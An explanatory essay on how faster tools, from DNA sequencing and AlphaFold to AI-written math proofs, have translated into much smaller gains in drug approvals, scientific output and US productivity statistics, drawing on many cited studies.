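By 2010, DNA sequencing was over a billion times faster than in the 1970s. Chemists could make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year as before, and robots had cut the cost of testing a molecule against a protein tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) reported in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this trend Eroom's law, reversing the name in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

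Scannell and colleagues give four explanations. New drugs have to improve on old ones, which become very cheap once their patents expire. Regulators demand more evidence after each safety scandal and rarely relax the rules. Companies kept adding staff and money, hoping to beat their rivals to market. They also moved from testing substances on animals or living tissue to screening huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, and overestimated how well success against the protein would predict success in patients.

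The first three explanations would have reduced the number of drugs per dollar no matter how well screening worked. So the trend doesn't show that faster screening was useless, and without it the decline might have been steeper. Counting drugs also gives a cure for hepatitis C the same weight as a slightly better blood pressure pill.

The fourth explanation has some direct support. In 2011, David Swinney and Jason Anthony traced the origins of 50 drugs with new mechanisms that US regulators had approved between 1999 and 2008. Researchers had found 28 of them by testing compounds on cells or animals and 17 by screening compounds against a chosen protein, even though the industry had concentrated on the second method.

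### Choosing better drugs to test

Other researchers argue that the industry sped up the wrong step, and that choosing the right target matters more than testing many molecules against it. Scannell moved towards this view in 2016, when he and Jim Bosley calculated that raising the correlation between a laboratory test and results in patients by 0.1 could help as much as testing 10 or even 100 times as many molecules. If the test is a poor guide, a larger search mostly finds molecules that do well in the test but not in patients.

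In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell points to two 2021 papers on AI in drug discovery by Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano, who concluded that better decisions about which molecules to take into trials would help more than making any step faster or cheaper.

DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen reported in 2016 that for every drug that reached the market, companies spent $430 million on work before human trials and $965 million on the trials, including the cost of failures. About 60% of drugs passed phase I trials, which mainly test safety. Only 36% passed phase II, usually the first real test of whether a drug works, and 62% passed the much larger phase III.

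| | Spending per approved drug |
|---|---|
| As DiMasi and colleagues estimated it | $1,395 million |
| If all work before human trials were free | $965 million |
| If twice as many drugs passed phase II | About $925 million |

Doubling the success rate in phase II would save slightly more than making every earlier step free. The saving is limited because more drugs would then go on to phase III, where each costs about $255 million to test. DiMasi and colleagues used confidential company records, so outsiders can't check their figures, but the comparison would hold even if the figures had fairly large errors.

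After a run of failures, AstraZeneca tried something like this, adopting stricter rules for choosing targets and working on fewer projects. The company reported in 2018 that the share of its candidate drugs that completed phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. Other things changed at AstraZeneca in those years, but an industry-wide analysis also suggests that the choice of target matters. Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if human genetics linked its target to the disease.

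Eroom's law, the long decline in new drugs per dollar of research spending, seems to have stopped holding around 2010. US regulators approved 21 new drugs that year and 50 in 2024. Spending rose too, but Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in 2020 that the number of drugs per dollar had also been rising. They credited better genetic information, greater willingness to drop weak projects, and a shift towards cancer and rare diseases. A drug for a rare disease often has no good older drug to beat, and regulators may accept a smaller trial, so part of the recovery came from choosing diseases for which new drugs were easier to get approved. Cheap DNA sequencing probably also contributed by helping researchers choose targets. If so, its main benefit came decades after the speed-up began.

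### AlphaFold and the trials that follow

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years, and laboratories had published fewer than 200,000 in about half a century. By 2022, AlphaFold's public database held more than 200 million predictions.

A thousandfold increase in available structures has led to a much smaller increase in measured research. In 2025 the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, estimated that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures than they otherwise would have, which is still a large effect for one tool. This increase also means that predictions helped people do experiments instead of replacing them, since a predicted shape makes laboratory data easier to interpret. But scientists who adopt a new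 tool early may have been getting more productive anyway, and a protein structure is only an early step towards a drug.

Trials take up most of the remaining time. DiMasi and colleagues found that it takes an average of 31 months to get from making a molecule to first testing it in people, and another 97 months to get to approval. If AI cut the first stage to nothing, a drug would reach patients in 97 months instead of 128, or 1.32 times faster. Amodei expects biology to advance by 50 to 100 years in the space of 5 to 10. A drug that entered trials at the start of that period would reach patients near the end of it.

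Trials can go faster in an emergency. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it 11 months later. Governments paid for manufacturing in advance, and the virus was spreading so quickly that within months enough volunteers had caught it to show whether the vaccine worked. A trial of a drug meant to slow dementia can't produce results that soon. Even for the vaccine, an instant design would have saved less than 1% of the time between the genome's publication and authorisation.

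### Chips that engineers can test before making them

In 1971, Intel's engineers drew the 2,300 transistors of its first microprocessor by hand. A leading AI chip now has more than 100 billion, too many for any team to draw by hand. From the late 1980s, engineers could write code describing what a circuit should do, and software would choose the components and work out how to connect them.

Sematech, a group of American chip makers, estimated in the 1990s that chip designers' productivity was growing by 21% a year, which compounds to about 45-fold over 20 years. It measured productivity in transistors per designer per month. This measure has some of the same problems as counting lines of code, because designers often copy whole blocks from earlier chips. But customers did get more capable chips, so much of the increase was real.

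Faster design helped with chips because simulation predicts fairly well whether a chip will work. Engineers know how each component behaves, and printing a complicated pattern costs a factory little more than printing a simple one. In drug development, by contrast, nobody can simulate what a new molecule will do in a human body over several years.

Checking designs has still become a problem. By Sematech's figures, chip complexity was growing 58% a year, much faster than designers' productivity, so companies needed bigger teams. In a survey Siemens published in 2024, only 14% of projects produced a chip that needed no corrections after its first manufacture, the lowest share in about 20 years. A mistake found at that stage means waiting months for the factory to make another version.

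### More researchers for the same progress

Keeping Moore's law going also took more and more people. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide progress into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, the number of researchers, measured as research spending divided by the pay of a skilled worker, rose 18-fold. Since the growth rate stayed about the same, each researcher's contribution to it must have fallen by a factor of 18, or nearly 7% a year, even though researchers' computers and software improved enormously.

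Bloom and his colleagues find a similar decline in drug research, where productivity has halved about every 20 years since 1970. This decline is slower than in Eroom's law, which has a halving time of nine years, partly because they adjust spending for skilled workers' pay, which has risen faster than other prices.

The size of the fall in research productivity depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling a chip's transistors meant adding 2,300 of them in 1971 and several billion in 2014, so a researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971. Percentages are still the right measure for the growth projections, which are about growth rates. If the trend continued, research labour, whether digital or human, would have to increase 18-fold over the next four decades just to keep chips improving at their old rate.

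### Four thousand problems and 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians don't need trials or factories, so faster thinking should help them more than almost anyone else. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported new results on ten research problems. The tokens used to find them cost roughly $2,000 in total.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 math manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If failed attempts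 took as long as successful ones, the total thinking time was about 32 hours for each problem with a result.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which determines how regularly prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width.

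The 4,000 problems were mostly separate, so OpenAI could work on as many at once as it had chips for. Reading the results is harder to divide among people, because only a few specialists can judge any one paper. If each manuscript took a specialist a week, all 722 would take about 15 working years from people who also have their own papers to write.

Some of the manuscripts needed correcting. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs within days, and they consider this normal for research at this level.

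### What a computer can check

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. None of the three withdrawn papers did. If the Lean proof is complete, a mathematician can know that the argument is valid without reading it. However, somebody still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains.

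Xena, a blog about Lean, gives the example of someone trying to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's usual symbol for whole numbers includes zero, so an obvious translation is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as properly written, but nobody could prove it.

The statement of the zeta function result takes nine lines and uses a standard definition, so an expert can check it quickly. Another company, Axiom, has used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to understand that theorem's statement take about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

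The code can also prove less than the paper does. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than it does. Xena has no reason to think that the remaining checks will fail, but people hadn't done many of them by mid-November.

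Even running the code can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena describes running out of memory while trying to check it and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

AI is also speeding up this kind of checking. Mathematicians with a subscription to a leading model can now verify their own papers in Lean, and Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, links to instructions. Lean experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but think a rushed one would waste resources and be more likely to do lasting damage.

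Even when a proof is known to be right, people have to understand it before they can build on it. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 could do new things with them, some of practical value. AI might also do that work, in which case the speed at which people read proofs would limit what they know more than what they can use. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences to help mathematicians understand major results from AI.

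### Two papers a month

The same pressure on readers has reached arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before peer review. Its volunteer moderators check that submissions meet basic standards. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives these figures for submissions in September of each year:

| Year | Submissions in September | Average growth per year since the previous row |
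|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 | |
| 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

arXiv's September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active at once, calling the cap a stopgap while it improves its tools. OpenAI did not contribute to this surge, since it posted its 722 manuscripts on GitHub, five days after the cap began.

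Gault (2026) reports that arXiv is receiving more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more sets of papers split from a single study. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small group of authors submits many of the poor papers, and that these can delay good papers by days or weeks. Extra output from some scientists is therefore slowing down others.

Submissions kept rising in the cap's first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September. This may be partly because the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. A post on the astrophysics blog telescoper (2026) predicts that members of large collaborations will take turns submitting. One month is too short to tell how much faster submissions would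 have grown without the cap.

Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteers' time now determines how much science enters the record, however much good work is done. Someone who uses AI agents to finish three sound papers in a month has to hold one back. The criticism is fair because the limit ignores quality, but the moderators don't have time to judge quality.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of how much a field learns. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared scientists who use AI in their research with those who don't. Physics World reports that the study drew on 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025. In the version Nature later published, AI users put out about three times as many papers, but the range of topics scientists studied shrank by about 5%. Productive scientists may be quicker to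 adopt AI, which would exaggerate its apparent effect on output. The narrowing would make sense if AI works best on questions that already have plenty of data.

### More hypotheses than experiments

Scientists report a similar mixture of faster work and longer queues. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, which is a speed-up of about 1.16 times for someone who works 45 hours a week. They put most of the saved time into more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

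These are people's own estimates, from a study led by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind. Earlier trials showed that such estimates can be far off. The answers about backlogs are probably more reliable than those about hours, because scientists can notice that their list of ideas has grown without having to imagine working without AI.

AI seems to help least with physical experiments, Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Part of the time it saves elsewhere goes into checking its work, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji find signs of this checking in over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages.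 Scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

A longer backlog could still be useful if scientists choose well from it. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 hypotheses a year, and one in ten on its list is right. If it picks at random, it makes about five discoveries whether the list has 100 ideas or 10,000. If AI can help it pick ideas with a one in five chance of being right, it makes about ten with the same staff and equipment.

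## National productivity figures from computers to AI

The price of a calculation fell roughly a trillionfold in the twentieth century, yet US output per hour has grown only 2.2% a year on average since 1947. In the year to the third quarter of 2026 it grew 2.4%, faster than in the 2010s but close to the long-run average. Economists disagree about whether AI has contributed to the recent pickup, but any contribution so far is small compared with the speed-ups people report on single tasks.

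### A trillionfold fall in the price of calculation

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares 253 machines with calculation by hand, which is assigned a speed of 1. A person working by hand takes about 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. In 1909 the manufacturer Burroughs reported that a clerk using its adding machine could add up a column six times as fast as one without it. By the 2000s, computers had improved on hand calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. An earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), estimated an improvement of 1 to 5 trillion times since 1900 after adjusting for inflation or wages, or 30% to 35% a year for a century.

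US output per hour has grown 2.2% a year since 1947, or about 5.6-fold in total. Even if computers had caused all of that growth, a trillionfold improvement in calculation would imply an exponent of only about 0.06, while the projections of digital workers imply exponents between 0.4 and 1.6. AI could raise output far more than computers have, because calculation is a much narrower task than thinking, but the comparison shows how little a huge speed-up can add when it applies to one kind of work.

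### Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Bove's *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* (2026) is one of many articles to apply the remark to AI.

Computers eventually showed up in the productivity statistics. Chad Syverson, in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), puts labour productivity growth at nearly 3.0% a year from 1995 to 2004, about twice the rate of the 2010s. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) reports that economists had agreed by the early 2000s that making computers and investing in them accounted for over a quarter of US economic growth in the boom, but that there was little evidence of wider benefits.

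Part of the delay was in the statistics. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates US GDP, didn't count software as investment until 1999. Daly (2026) recalls in *The AI Moment?* that official figures during 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration in productivity, and that later revisions dated its start to before 1995.

Computers were also a small part of the economy in 1987. By Hulten's theorem, an input that accounts for 1% of costs and improves by 30% a year adds about 0.3 percentage points to growth. If companies buy more of it and its share doubles to 2%, the same improvement adds about 0.6 points.

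The productivity boom ended while computing was still improving quickly. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation fell rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed. Productivity growth had slowed about a decade earlier, so slower progress in computing can't have started the slowdown.

### Factories built around a steam engine

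In a 1990 article, the economic historian Paul David compared Solow's puzzle with the spread of electric motors. Motors began driving factory machinery in the early 1880s, but the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* reports that by 1900 they supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. The first factories to use electricity often replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later, owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. Devine (1983) concludes in *From Shafts to Wires* that electricity saved energy but mattered more because it let factories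 get more output from the same labour and capital.

David attributed much of the delay to the cost of replacing factories that still worked. Motors became common only in the 1920s, when total factor productivity in 13 of the 14 main branches of US manufacturing grew faster than in the previous decade.

Daly, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares banks that use AI to review loan documents with steam-powered factories that installed an electric motor. The AI saves time, but the rest of the loan process stays the same. A motor that turned ten times faster wouldn't have helped such a factory much.

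Companies can adopt AI without rebuilding anything, so they may not need the forty years that electric motors took. But we remember electric motors because they succeeded. A slow start isn't evidence of a later boom, because a technology that was never going to matter much would also have had little effect in its first twenty years.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson proposed a second explanation, based on how statisticians count investment. If a company pays staff to build an office, statisticians count the office as output, but if it pays the same staff to reorganise work around a new technology, they count the wages as a cost and record no output, even though the company will benefit for years.

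Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of sales a year. In the second year, ten of them stop selling and redesign the firm's methods. In the third year they return to selling, and the new methods bring in an extra $200,000.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $10.0 million | $9.0 million | $10.2 million |
| Value of the new methods, which nobody records | – | $1.0 million | – |
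| True output | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | $10.2 million |
| Measured growth in output per worker | – | −10% | +13% |
| True growth in output per worker | – | 0% | +2% |

Measured productivity first falls and then rises above its true level, in a J shape. The extra 2% at the end is the return on $1 million of unrecorded capital, so the firm's correctly measured total factor productivity hasn't changed.

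Syverson writes that measured productivity could understate actual productivity for well over a decade, and that the accumulated error for earlier technologies could exceed 10%. Slow measured growth is consistent with either the J-curve or a technology that has little effect on productivity. Telling them apart requires a separate estimate of the hidden investment.

The hidden investment also has to keep rising to hold measured growth down. If companies spend a steady 2% of output on it, measured output is always 2% too low but grows at the right rate. To lower measured growth by one percentage point every year for five years, the hidden spending would have to reach 5% of national output. That seems unlikely so far, since the median American company in the CFO data planned to spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on AI in 2026.

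### US productivity in 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first estimated that productivity grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) later raised the estimate to 2.4%, with output up 2.6% and hours up 0.2%.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
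| 1995 to 2004 | Nearly 3.0% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

In the third quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. The first estimate had been 3.6%, and quarterly figures often swing this much. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1% over the year.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Syverson dates the faster growth from mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, and notes that Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates around that time. Generative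 AI therefore cannot have started the pickup, but it could have become the main cause since. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, expect AI to have large and lasting effects.

### Building data centres and using AI

Investment in AI can raise GDP before anyone does useful work with the technology. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, while investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that data centres and related investment produced about 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025.

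Imports make the contribution smaller than such figures suggest. If a company spends $10 billion on an American data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, GDP rises by only $4 billion. The $4 billion counts even if the data centre stands idle. If the company builds an identical one the next year, GDP stays at the higher level but doesn't grow further. Construction also takes working hours, so it raises output per hour only if it produces more per hour than the average job.

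Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, lists the four categories that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis use to track AI's contribution to GDP growth: computing equipment, software, research and development, and data centre construction. All four measure what companies spend on building or buying technology, not what an accountant or a nurse gets done with it.

Business spending on AI services does not by itself add to GDP. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI and sells the same legal work at the same price as before, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $1 million and the law firm's falls by the same amount. GDP grows only if the law firm produces more, or produces the same amount with less of its other inputs.

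Once a data centre is running, it adds to the capital available per hour of work. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, estimates that growth in capital per hour added about 0.3 points a year to US labour productivity growth in the 2010s and 0.9 points a year from 2023. Total factor productivity growth rose only modestly. AI investment may not account for the whole increase in capital's contribution, because hours worked have barely grown, which also raises capital per hour.

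### From hours saved to output

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked a national sample of Americans how much time generative AI saved them at work. In November 2025 they estimated that it was saving 1.6% of all working hours, including those of people who didn't use it. They calculated that this could have raised US labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release.

If workers use all the saved time to do more of the same work, the amount of labour they supply effectively rises by about 1.6%. With labour receiving 60% of national income, output would rise by about 1.0% if companies kept the same buildings and equipment, and by 1.6% if they expanded those in proportion. Bick and his colleagues' figure lies between the two.

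The 1.3% works out to about 0.5 percentage points a year over the period it covers. Tamkin and McCrory's original estimate from Claude conversations was 1.8 points a year, and Anthropic's later estimate for business use, which allowed for failed tasks, was 1.0. The survey-based figure is lower partly because it reflects how much people were already using AI, while Anthropic assumed that the whole economy would adopt it within ten years.

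Half a percentage point would explain most of the pickup in productivity growth since the 2010s, but that figure assumes people estimate their time savings correctly and spend the saved time on equally valuable work. METR's first trial casts doubt on people's estimates of their own speed, and in another survey the time people saved was almost uncorrelated with the change in their output. The conversion from time saved to output also leaves out improvements in quality and work people wouldn't have done without AI, so AI's effect could be larger.

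### Has the acceleration begun?

Fortune (2026) reports Brynjolfsson's estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade, and his view that the economy is moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". His evidence included a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept growing. But the revision removed only about 0.25% of US jobs, so it can explain only about a quarter of a point of extra productivity growth. The Nightly's article gives a lower estimate for 2025, 1.9%. The Decoder notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm.

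Philip Luck argues the opposite in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. He thinks companies kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and have since let their workforces shrink relative to output. Annual growth in hours worked has been about 1.3 percentage points lower than in 2013 to 2019, while output has grown at nearly the same rate as before. In the 1990s boom, by contrast, output growth sped up.

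Labour-saving AI would also reduce the hours needed for the same output, so Luck compared industries. Those that had kept the most surplus workers later had the sharpest slowdown in hours. He also tried six measures of exposure to AI, one based on about two million Claude conversations. None predicted in which industries hours would slow or productivity growth would speed up.

Luck's industry figures for productivity stop in 2024, before coding agents became common. A company can let a surplus worker go only once, so his explanation becomes harder to believe the longer the faster growth lasts. Since 2022, productivity has grown about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than the 1.3% he gives for the earlier period. For cuts to surplus staff to explain all of that over four years, companies would have needed to start with over 4% more hours of work than necessary.

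Other comparisons between industries find slightly more evidence that AI raised productivity. Syverson found that sectors where more firms used AI had a larger increase in their contribution to productivity growth, but the relationship was weak enough that it could have been chance. It became more than twice as strong when he left out retail, whose contribution rose a lot despite little use of AI, though he warns against dropping a sector because it doesn't fit. Highfill and Samuels found faster productivity growth after 2021 in industries that used AI heavily, but the result weakened when they changed the assumed date of AI's arrival. Only 4.4% of companies used AI in 2023, the last year they studied, so something else probably caused much of the difference.

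The clearest sign of a gain is in the information sector, which includes software and AI companies. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity there has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. But the sector produces only about 5% of US GDP. If its productivity grew 5 percentage points a year faster than before, national productivity growth would rise by about a quarter of a point. Some of the sector's gain may also come from selling AI rather than using it.

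The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that divides history into periods of fast and slow growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57% chance that the United States is in a fast period judging by labour productivity, but only 21% judging by total factor productivity. It gave similarly mixed results for the 1990s boom with data only up to 1997. That is mildly encouraging, but the comparison is with a single period that did become a boom. We would also need to know how often similar results were not followed by one.

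### What the statistics miss

Some of AI's benefits will never appear in GDP. If someone uses a free chatbot to write a legal letter instead of paying a lawyer $200, they may be just as well served, but GDP falls by $200. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and estimated its benefit to users at $97 billion for 2024. That is about 0.3% of GDP, which is substantial for a new product but too small for the economy to have been transformed without GDP showing it.

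Better quality is also hard to measure. If an accountant uses AI to find more errors but charges the same fee, statisticians will record the same output unless they adjust the price for quality. Sytsma points out that this adjustment is harder for hospitals and law firms than for car factories. The headline productivity figure also leaves out government and non-profit organisations, so time saved by a teacher in a state school doesn't appear in it.

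AI companies' own output is also hard to measure. Highfill and Samuels explain that the national accounts have no separate line for AI, and that companies often get it free or as part of other software. But statisticians had trouble measuring quality and free services long before ChatGPT, so these gaps can hide an acceleration in productivity only if they are growing.

### How large an effect would have to be

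Productivity growth varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, such as recessions and bad weather. Suppose this variation is typically about one percentage point. Averaging over n years reduces it to 1/√n points, and an effect usually has to be about twice that size before we can distinguish it from chance. The number of years needed is therefore

n = (2 / extra growth per year)²

| Extra growth per year | Source of the estimate | Years needed |
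|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | Acemoglu, for total factor productivity | About 800 |
| 0.5 points | Bick, Blandin and Deming | 16 |
| 1.0 point | Anthropic, business use with failed tasks | 4 |
| 1.8 points | Tamkin and McCrory | Just over 1 |

These times are, if anything, too short, because they assume we know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI. By the same formula, growth would need to stay 0.7 points above its 2010s rate for about eight years before we could be confident that the pickup was more than luck, and it has done so for about four. Syverson mentions boosters of AI who expect it to add 5 to 10 points a year. An effect that large would stand out within a year, and it has not yet appeared.
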